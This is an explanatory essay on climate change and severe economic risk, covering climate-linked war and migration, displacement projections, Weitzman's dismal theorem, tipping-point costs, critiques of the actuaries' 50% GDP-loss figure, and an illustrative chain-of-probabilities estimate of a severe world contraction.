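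Warming also changes borders and opens new territory. Italy and Switzerland agreed to move part of their Alpine border because a melting glacier had shifted the ridge that marked it. This shows that neighbours on good terms can settle such matters easily. In the Arctic, retreating ice is opening shipping routes and exposing minerals, but most known resources lie in waters where one country already has recognised rights.

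A newer concern is that one country might try to cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. If a neighbour's monsoon then failed, its government might blame the spraying, whether or not it was the cause. Kemp and colleagues list such experiments as a possible cause of "warm wars" between great powers. There is no precedent for judging how likely this is.

Migration has contributed to at least one major war. In 1970 a cyclone struck East Pakistan, now Bangladesh. Anger at the government's poor response added to support for a party that wanted autonomy, which won the election a few weeks later. The army's attempt to suppress the movement led to a civil war, and about 10 million refugees fled to India, which entered the war in December 1971. The United States and the Soviet Union both sent warships to the region. The political conflict was much older than the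 cyclone, so the storm was at most a contributing cause. But the case shows that a regional disaster can contribute to a war between states without first damaging the world economy.

Kemp and colleagues also worry that nuclear states might collapse. They mapped places that could average more than 29°C by about 2070 and found that many overlap with countries rated fragile in 2021, some of which have nuclear weapons or are near countries that do. A government that lost control of its territory might also lose control of its weapons. But countries can change a great deal in 50 years, so the 2021 ratings may not hold. The breakup of the Soviet Union in 1991 is a reassuring precedent, though only one. Russian output fell by about 40% during the following decade, yet nobody used a nuclear weapon and no warhead is known to have gone missing.

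#### Whether moderate damage adds much to the risk

Sceptics argue that if warming costs the world a few per cent of income, it should add little to the causes of major war. Bad housing rules and underfunded research may cost as much, and hardly anyone blames them for the risk of nuclear war. Others object that economic models leave out war, so their small totals are no basis for concluding that war is unlikely. Sceptics answer that a political crisis needs a trigger, and that the models do cover the most plausible triggers, which are losses of food, water and income.

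This answer is convincing for the average country but weaker for South Asia, where losses could be several times the world average and two nuclear powers share a disputed border. The 1970 cyclone did almost no damage to world output. Climate change is probably a minor cause of great-power war, but even a small contribution matters because such a war could be so destructive. If the chance of a nuclear war this century were 10% and warming raised it by a twentieth, the chance would rise to 10.5%.

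### Counting displaced people

Some people flee a flood within hours and return the next week, while others leave gradually as their wells turn salty or their harvests shrink. Most stay in their own country because moving abroad costs more and usually requires permission. Forced and chosen moves are often hard to tell apart. A farmer who takes a city job after drought ruins a third harvest may have left because of the drought, the wage or both.

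The Internal Displacement Monitoring Centre counted 45.8 million movements caused by disasters in 2024, nearly all by storms, floods and other weather. It counts someone who flees twice as two movements. The total was a record, but about 11 million of the movements were in the United States, mostly hurricane evacuations. At the end of the year, 9.8 million people were still living away from home within their own countries because of disasters, compared with 73.5 million because of conflict and violence. These counts mostly miss people who leave because of slow environmental changes.

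#### The projection of 216 million

The World Bank's *Groundswell* report (2021) projected that slow climate changes could make up to 216 million people move within their own countries by 2050. Its modellers divided six developing regions into small squares and estimated how water supply, crop yields and other local conditions had affected where people settled. They then projected the population of each square twice, with and without further climate change, and allowed for rising seas. If a district would have 100,000 people in 2050 without climate change and 92,000 with it, the model counts 8,000 climate migrants.

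The estimate of 216 million migrants is the top of the range for a pessimistic scenario with very high emissions and unequal development. The lowest estimate, for a scenario with low emissions, is 44 million. The projection leaves out people who move abroad or flee sudden disasters, as well as most rich countries and many small islands. It also relies on past settlement patterns, which may not hold in a hotter climate.

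Even the highest figure is only about 3% of the projected population of those regions, and the migration would be spread over three decades. China has about 300 million rural migrant workers, and its economy grew rapidly as they moved. But those workers mostly went to better jobs, and people leaving failing farms may arrive in cities where there are none.

### Why people exposed are not people displaced

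Much larger numbers come from research on the "human climate niche", the range of climates in which most people have lived. Kemp and colleagues report that for thousands of years population density has peaked where the average temperature is about 13°C. About 30 million people now live where the average exceeds 29°C, mostly in the Sahara and on the Gulf coast. With high emissions and fast population growth, about 2 billion people would live in places that hot by 2070.

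In 2023, Timothy Lenton and colleagues compared where people live with the historical relationship between climate and population density. They estimated that more than 600 million people already live outside the human climate niche, and that 2.7°C of warming would put about a third of humanity outside it by the end of the century.

None of these figures is a forecast of migration. The projection assumes that the 2 billion people are still living in very hot areas in 2070. Most of the 600 million people already outside the niche have not left. Niamey, the capital of Niger, averages about 29°C, and its population has more than tripled since 1990. People stay in hot places because of jobs, family and land, and millions have moved to the Gulf states for work. The niche also reflects where farming and cities happened to develop, so its edge is not the limit of what people can survive.

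Earlier forecasts were based on the mistaken assumption that people exposed to environmental threats would be displaced. The ecologist Norman Myers added up the people living in threatened areas and warned of 200 million environmental refugees. In 2005, researchers at the United Nations University warned of a possible 50 million by 2010. No such wave of refugees appeared, and the population of many supposedly threatened areas grew.

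### People who cannot afford to leave

A drought can use up the savings a family needs to move, just when it has most reason to leave. Suppose a family has $200 and needs $150 for bus fares and the first month's rent in a city. If a failed harvest costs the family $100, it can no longer afford to leave, even though it could now make a much better living in the city than on the farm. Researchers call people in this position trapped populations.

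Cristina Cattaneo and Giovanni Peri found, using data from 115 countries between 1960 and 2000, that higher temperatures increased migration to cities and abroad from middle-income countries but reduced it from the poorest ones. In 2022, Hélène Benveniste and colleagues projected that by 2100 climate change would cut emigration among the poorest people by more than 10% in a middle scenario and by up to 35% in more pessimistic ones. Low migration can therefore mean either that people are coping well or that they are too poor to leave.

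Some people stay because they would rather accept a lower income than leave their community, not because they are trapped. A projection that counts them all as future migrants does not account for that choice.

### When migration helps and when it causes a crisis

Economic models show large gains when people can move freely, and some direct evidence supports this. In 2008 Gharad Bryan, Shyamal Chowdhury and Mushfiq Mobarak offered poor families in rural Bangladesh about $8.50, roughly the cost of a return bus ticket, if someone left to look for work during the hungry season before the harvest. Many accepted, and families who sent someone because of the offer consumed about 30% more. A much larger version of the programme later failed to increase migration.

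Migrants send money home, which helps relatives survive a bad harvest without moving. Their destinations gain workers but may run short of housing, water and school places, especially when many people arrive at once.

Even a small inflow can cause a political crisis. About 1.3 million people sought asylum in Europe in 2015, roughly one for every 400 residents. Governments brought back border checks, and anti-immigration parties gained votes in several countries. But the European Union's economy grew by about 2% in both 2015 and 2016. The crisis did more to tighten migration policy than to reduce output, and closed borders would increase the losses of people who need to leave a hotter climate.

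There is little evidence that climate migration usually leads to conflict. *A Systematic Review of Statistical Evidence on Climate-Related Migration, Immobility, and Conflict* (Merschroth, Lohr and colleagues, 2026) found no general effect and large gaps in the research. The clearest exception is in the Sahel, the dry belt south of the Sahara. When the rains fail there, herders move their animals onto farmland before the harvest, and fights break out over crops and grazing. Eoin McGuirk and Nathan Nunn found that drought increases this violence less in countries where herders have more power in the national government.

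## Estimating the chance of a severe economic contraction

A warming climate has never caused a world economic collapse, so there are no past cases from which to estimate a rate. The closest evidence comes from contractions with other causes, mainly wars and financial crises.

### How far output has fallen before

In 2008 Robert Barro and José Ursúa collected records of output per person for about 35 countries, many of them going back to 1870. They found roughly 150 falls of at least 10%. The average fall was a little over 20% and took about three and a half years from peak to trough. Each year, a country had a 3–4% chance of entering such a fall.

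The table combines some of their national figures with World Bank estimates for the whole world.

| Contraction | Fall in output per person |
|---|---|
| Germany, end of the Second World War | 74% |
| Greece, 1939–42 | 66% |
| United States, 1929–33 | 29% |
| World, 1930–32 | about 18% |
| World, 1945–46 | about 15% |

Neither fall in world output was a severe contraction, which requires output per person to stay at least a quarter below its peak for ten years. Even in the Great Depression, American output was that low for only about three years. Some countries have had severe contractions, including Ukraine, where output per person more than halved in the 1990s and took about 13 years to recover to three quarters of its Soviet peak.

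World output falls less than national output because countries' economies rarely collapse at the same time. In 1944, American factories were producing at record levels while much of Europe was in ruins. Africa, South Asia, South-East Asia, the Middle East and Latin America together produce a little over a fifth of world output at market prices, so if they all lost 40% of their output, world output would fall by about 9%. Warming could therefore devastate most hot countries without causing a severe contraction of the world economy. A contraction that large would also require deep losses in the United States, China or Europe.

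The absence of a severe contraction since 1870 is only mildly reassuring. If the chance of one from any cause were 0.3% a year, there would be a 63% chance of seeing none in 155 years, but still a 20% chance of at least one in the next 75.

### Weitzman's dismal theorem

Weitzman (2009) argued in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* that this lack of experience matters more than the most likely outcome. If the probability distribution has a fat tail, meaning that the probability of a disaster falls only slowly as its severity increases, the expected loss can be unlimited.

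The argument starts with what an extra dollar in the future is worth today:

value = β × E[(C / C₀)^(−η)].

C is future consumption per person and C₀ is today's. β is a discount for waiting, and E means the average over all possible futures, weighted by probability. As with equity weights, η measures how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer. If η is 2, a dollar is worth 100 times as much to people with a tenth of today's consumption as it is to people today.

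The table uses invented probabilities in which each further tenfold fall in consumption is ten times less likely.

| Consumption falls to | Chance | Value of an extra dollar | Chance × value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 of today's | 1% | 100 | 1 |
| 1/100 | 0.1% | 10,000 | 10 |
| 1/1,000 | 0.01% | 1,000,000 | 100 |

Each row adds ten times as much as the one above it, so the total grows without limit. If each further fall were a thousand times less likely instead, the rows would add 1, 0.1 and 0.01, and the total would settle at about 1.1.

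Weitzman expected a fat tail because scientists must estimate the spread of possible outcomes as well as the average. If they knew the spread of a bell curve exactly, the chance of a result at least five standard deviations above the average would be about 1 in 3.5 million, but it would be roughly 1 in 3,700 if they had to infer the spread from about ten observations. When the logarithm of consumption has a tail of this kind, the average in the formula is infinite for any positive η.

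The result also assumes that consumption can fall arbitrarily close to zero and that the value of an extra dollar rises without limit as it does. World income per person is about $13,000 a year, and nobody could survive on a hundredth of that, or $130. The infinite expected loss therefore comes from incomes at which everyone would already be dead. Weitzman limited the loss using a value for the survival of civilisation. This makes the expected loss finite, but it then depends heavily on a value that nobody knows how to set.

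#### The replies

Nordhaus (2010) accepted the mathematics but argued that the theorem holds only under limited conditions on uncertainty and risk aversion. If people placed no limit on the value of avoiding ruin, they would spend almost everything they had to remove a tiny risk of an asteroid strike, and they don't. Nordhaus also ran the DICE model with very high climate sensitivity. Catastrophe occurred only when sensitivity was high, damage rose very steeply with temperature, and governments failed to respond as the evidence came in.

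Weitzman could answer that governments may respond too late, because CO2 stays in the air and the oceans delay the warming. But the worst outcomes are still less likely if governments can learn as they go than if they must make one irrevocable choice.

Robert Pindyck argued in the same 2011 symposium that the case for strict limits on emissions doesn't require a fat tail. If there is any cap on the value of an extra dollar, a thin-tailed distribution with a high chance of moderate disaster can justify more spending than a fat-tailed one. He added that pandemics and nuclear terrorism may also have fat tails, and no society can spend without limit on each.

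Weitzman (2011) replied that he was far more committed to the basic idea than to its technical form. The basic idea still holds despite the criticism, because the result of a cost-benefit calculation can change completely with the assumed chance of the worst outcomes. However, the evidence on extreme warming has improved. Weitzman's 2009 article assumed about a 5% chance that doubling CO2 would cause more than 7°C of warming, whereas the IPCC's 2021 assessment gives a similar chance of more than 5°C. The theorem cannot give the probability of a contraction, because it starts from an assumption about how quickly probabilities fall as outcomes become more extreme.

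### What tipping points might cost

In 2021 Simon Dietz, James Rising, Thomas Stoerk and Gernot Wagner tried to estimate the economic cost of part of that tail. They combined published models of eight tipping points, including permafrost, the two large ice sheets, the Amazon and the AMOC, and ran them together thousands of times. In their main estimate, tipping points raised the harm from an extra tonne of CO2 by about 25%, with about a 10% chance of more than doubling it. Tipping points also lowered world consumption by around 1% at 3°C of warming and 1.4% at 6°C. Barrage and Nordhaus added the 3°C figure to DICE.

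Steve Keen, Timothy Lenton and others objected that an extra loss of 1.4% could not be right for a planet 6°C warmer, with ice sheets melting and forests dying back. Dietz and colleagues acknowledged that their figure was probably too low, because it omits some tipping points and many of the ways tipping points could do harm.

For example, they estimated that a weaker AMOC would slightly reduce total damage because it would cool countries that were otherwise getting too hot. Their calculation left out the shift in tropical rains and the loss of European harvests, which are the main reasons to fear a collapse. Kemp and colleagues cite another study in which tipping points raised the best carbon price as much as eightfold, so the 25% figure is far from settled.

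As a rough illustration, if an AMOC collapse cut output in Europe, India and West Africa by an invented figure of 20%, world output would fall by about 5%. Europe produces about a fifth of world output, and India and West Africa together produce about 4%. The fall would be larger than in the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic and could last for generations, but it would be a fifth of the size of a severe contraction. To cause a severe contraction, the collapse would have to set off something else, such as a wave of export bans or a major war.

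### Where the 50% figure comes from

The actuaries' estimate of a 50% loss of GDP between 2070 and 2090 is the best-known forecast of a disaster on this scale. In its 2025 report, the IFoA says the figure came from "reverse stress testing" in its 2023 paper. In such a test, an insurer assumes it has gone bankrupt and works backwards to find events that could have caused it.

*The Emperor's New Climate Scenarios* applies this to the world economy. It assumes that all output disappears at 4°C, 5°C or 6°C of warming and draws an S-shaped curve from almost no damage today to total loss at that temperature. It then assumes 0.3°C of warming per decade, which brings the world to 3°C by about 2080. The loss at 3°C is about 30% if total loss occurs at 6°C and about 80% if it occurs at 4°C, and the 50% figure lies within that range.

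The paper itself says that the approach "does not explicitly model the impact" of the risks. It contains no calculation of harvests, deaths or wars, so the temperature of ruin largely determines the result. A curve that gives a 30% loss at 3°C and a nearly total loss, say 95%, at 5°C is roughly

loss = 1 / (1 + e^(−1.9 × (warming − 3.45))).

Stretching this curve so that ruin occurs at 10°C instead of 6°C reduces the loss at 3°C from 30% to about 4%. Nobody has evidence that could establish what temperature would cause ruin, if any would.

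The wording also changed between the two papers. In 2023 the actuaries asked "at what point do we expect 50% GDP destruction", which assumes the destruction will happen and leaves only the date open. In 2025 they cited the answer as a finding that the world should "expect" such a loss. A reverse stress test is a sensible way to find out what could ruin an insurer, but it doesn't show how likely that is.

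The IFoA defends its caution by arguing that a prudent assessor would start from the highest estimate of loss and lower it only when evidence shows it is too high. This rule is reasonable for an insurer deciding how much money to hold in reserve, but when it is used to estimate a probability, the highest published figure determines the answer.

#### Losses that turn into a contraction

If baseline income per person grows by 2% a year, losing half of it in 2080 would still leave people about 1.5 times as rich as today. But the actuaries' curve is steep enough that income would later contract. In the version above, warming of 0.03°C a year reduces the growth rate by about 5.7 percentage points times the share of output already lost. Once that share passes 35%, in the mid-2080s, the reduction exceeds the baseline growth of 2% and income starts to fall. If warming continued at the same pace to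 almost 4°C, income would be a quarter below its peak by about 2110.

The curve implies a severe contraction, but mostly in the next century and only if one already assumes that 6°C of warming would cause total ruin.

#### The ratings for 2050

The IFoA puts the chance of losing at least a quarter of GDP by 2050 at 40–60%. On its dashboard, it justifies this with the retracted 19% estimate by Kotz and colleagues and the "high range of uncertainty" about how the risks interact. Uncertainty is a reason to give a wide range of probabilities, but it cannot by itself justify a range around 50%.

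The actuaries did not make such a rating for deaths because they found too little research to base one on. The IFoA later clarified that its severity table is not a forecast of deaths, and added that this does not mean 3°C of warming is safe.

#### What the 2026 report adds

In their 2026 report, Trust and colleagues repeat the 50% figure and credit the method to Steve Keen. Their new material is mostly about climate sensitivity. Satellite measurements show the planet gaining heat about twice as fast as some decades ago, and faster than most climate models predict. Recent warming and some evidence from the distant past also point to a sensitivity near the top of the IPCC's range. If sensitivity were 4°C instead of 3°C, the estimate of warming in 2100 under the medium scenario would rise from 2.9°C to about 3.3°C, using the earlier square-root rule. Higher sensitivity would make severe damage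 more likely, but it isn't evidence for the curve that converts temperature into lost output.

The 2025 dashboard rated 3°C of warming by 2050 as "Possible to Likely", but in the new report Trust and colleagues call it a "low-probability scenario" that would require both high climate sensitivity and further acceleration of warming.

They also cite a scenario from Britain's Climate Financial Risk Forum in which climate and nature shocks shrink world GDP by 15–20% over five years. Unlike the 50% figure, this is clearly a fall from an earlier level, about as deep as the Great Depression was worldwide. The forum designed it as a severe but plausible test for banks and insurers and did not estimate its probability.

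Other researchers have asked experts to draw the damage curve. Altiorem's *Recalibrating climate risk* reports that these curves give losses of 43–88% at 3–4°C of warming, but that past disaster data cannot distinguish them from much flatter ones. The high figures therefore reflect those experts' beliefs, and another panel might have drawn a very different curve.

### Climate Endgame and its critics

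Kemp and colleagues give four reasons to think that climate change could cause a global catastrophe.

The first is historical. Changes in climate contributed to the fall or transformation of several past societies and to all five great mass extinctions. But those societies mostly depended on local harvests and could not import grain from another continent. Kemp and colleagues themselves warn against applying such cases directly to the modern world.

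Climate change could also trigger another catastrophe, such as a war between major powers or a new epidemic. The evidence on war suggests that climate change would add only a little to the risk, but that the harm could be enormous.

A third possibility is that several moderate problems combine. Poor harvests, bank failures and a loss of trust in governments could each make the others worse, in what Kemp and colleagues call a "synchronous failure". Their example is the financial crisis of 2007–08, which spread around the world within months. That crisis lowered world output by only a little over 1%, so a severe contraction would need a far more destructive chain of problems.

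The last route is that warming might do little harm in normal times but prevent people from recovering after a different disaster. For example, farmers who had lost their fertiliser, fuel and trade in a nuclear war would find it harder to feed survivors in a hotter and less predictable climate. Any estimate that covers only climate change would leave out this kind of damage.

Matthew Burgess, Roger Pielke Jr. and Justin Ritchie replied to Kemp and colleagues in 2022 that researchers already pay too much attention to implausibly high emissions, and that overstating a catastrophe can do harm, just as understating it can. This criticism applies to some of the evidence Kemp and colleagues cite, such as simulations in which low clouds break up and add about 8°C of warming. In those simulations, the clouds broke up only at around 1,200 parts per million of CO2, almost three times the present level.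 Under the newest emissions scenarios, CO2 is very unlikely to reach that concentration this century.

Kemp and colleagues dispute the claim that extreme climate scenarios get too much attention. They report that IPCC reports mention warming of 3°C or more less often than its likelihood would justify, and that only 9% of about 2,100 papers on climate and health discussed extreme effects or systemic risk. Both sides may be right, since hundreds of papers apply RCP8.5 to crops or rivers, while very few examine how a food crisis might lead to a financial crisis or armed conflict. More research on these knock-on effects would be valuable even if it found that the risk was low.

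### Ord's and Halstead's estimates

Kemp and colleagues decline to give a probability, but two other writers have. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord estimated a chance of about 1 in 1,000 that climate change causes an existential catastrophe within a century, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which civilisation never recovers. He found no known way for even extreme warming to do this, because large areas would remain cool enough for people to live and farm. Most of his estimate is an allowance for mechanisms nobody has thought of.

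John Halstead reached a lower figure in 2022. He built several models of how warming might directly cause extinction and could not get the risk above 1 in 100,000. His best guess for the indirect risk, mainly from war between great powers, was around 1 in 100,000, and he struggled to get that risk above 1 in 1,000. He reasoned that warming above 6°C had become very unlikely, that food production should keep growing, and that climate is a weak cause of war compared with politics.

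Ord's figure (0.1%) and Halstead's best guess for the indirect routes (0.001%) are estimates of the chance that civilisation permanently collapses, which is far less likely than a severe contraction. Converting them into estimates of a severe contraction would require knowing how often one leads to permanent collapse. If one in 50 did, Ord's figure would imply a 5% chance of a severe contraction and Halstead's would imply 0.05%. The one in 50 is a guess, and the two results still differ by a factor of 100.

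### A chain of probabilities

A more transparent method is to split the question into three steps. The world reaches a certain temperature by 2100, the warming causes a food or war shock that cuts world output per person by at least a quarter, and output then fails to recover within ten years. For each band of warming,

chance = chance of the warming × chance of the shock at that warming × chance that recovery fails after the shock.

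The warming probabilities used below roughly follow the earlier calculation for three emissions paths. The other inputs are illustrative but have some basis. Below 3°C, the 1% chance of a shock consists of half a percentage point for war and half a point for food. The war figure comes from the earlier example, in which warming raised the chance of nuclear war from 10% to 10.5%. The chance of a shock rises with temperature because harvests suffer more and an AMOC collapse becomes more likely.

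History gives some guidance on how long recovery might take. After 1945, West Germany and Japan took about seven years to return to three quarters of their earlier peaks, while Ukraine took about 13 years after the Soviet collapse. West Germany and Japan had help from a rich country that had escaped the destruction, and after a worldwide shock there might be no such country to help.

| Warming by 2100 | Chance of this warming | Chance that it causes the shock | Chance that recovery fails | Result |
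|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 3°C | 65% | 1% | 30% | 0.20% |
| 3–4°C | 30% | 4% | 40% | 0.48% |
| Above 4°C | 5% | 15% | 50% | 0.38% |
| **Total** | **100%** | | | **about 1%** |

Almost two thirds of the total comes from warming below 4°C, because it is much more likely than higher warming. The next table shows how the total changes with the inputs.

| Change in the inputs | Chance of a severe contraction |
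|---|---|
| None | 1.05% |
| Chance of passing 4°C doubles to 10%, with 3–4°C falling to 25% | 1.3% |
| Every chance of a shock doubles | 2.1% |
| Every chance that recovery fails halves | 0.5% |
| Optimistic: shocks at 0.2%, 1% and 5%; failed recovery at 20%, 30% and 40% | 0.2% |
| Pessimistic: shocks at 4%, 12% and 35%; failed recovery at 50%, 60% and 70% | 4.7% |

The chance of a shock affects the total much more than the chance of extreme heat does, and it has the least evidence of any input. A reasonable person could defend any total from about 0.2% to 5%. A 40–60% chance by 2050 would require inputs far outside the range that research on food and war supports.

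#### Treating linked risks as independent

Each step in the chain depends on the one before it, and ignoring this can make a disaster seem much less likely than it is. In the first table, the chance of a shock averaged over all temperatures is 2.6%, and the average chance that recovery fails is 34%. Multiplying these averages by the 5% chance of passing 4°C gives 0.04%. The correct figure for warming above 4°C is 0.38%, more than eight times as high, because shocks are more likely and recovery is harder at those temperatures.

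The same error affects estimates of harvest risk. Suppose four grain regions each have a 20% chance of a poor harvest. If the regions were independent, all four would have poor harvests together in only 0.16% of years. But suppose one year in ten brings a weather pattern that raises each region's chance to 70%, while in other years the chance is about 14%. Each region still has a poor harvest in 20% of years on average, but all four have one together in about 2.4% of years, 15 times as often.

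#### Reading a relative loss as a contraction

Bilal and Känzig's 95% interval for the loss from 3°C of warming runs from 29% to 77%. These losses are measured against a growing baseline, so although the whole interval is above 25%, it does not imply that a severe contraction is at least 95% likely. World Commerce Review's *Understanding the economic losses from climate change* calculates that the world economy would still grow by 125% with losses on Bilal and Känzig's scale, compared with almost 300% using an older estimate by Nordhaus and Boyer.

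A relative loss can still become a contraction if growth is weak, which is a slower route that the chain above leaves out. If income per person would grow by only 0.5% a year without further warming, a relative loss of 48% after 75 years would leave people a quarter poorer than today, even without famine or war. If there were a 5% chance of growth that slow and a 10% chance of a loss that large, this route would add 0.5 percentage points to the total. Slow growth would also make a large loss more likely, because there would be less money for adaptation.

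#### How much a 1% chance matters

A 1% risk of a severe contraction is a small expected loss if only output is counted. If a contraction lowered output by 40% for ten years, a 1% chance of it would be an expected loss of about 4% of one year's output. Ordinary climate damage of 2% a year adds up to the same loss in two years. The expected loss is larger if output never recovers, because it then continues every year. This calculation also omits deaths from a war or famine large enough to shrink the world economy by 40%, which are the main reason to worry about a risk this small.
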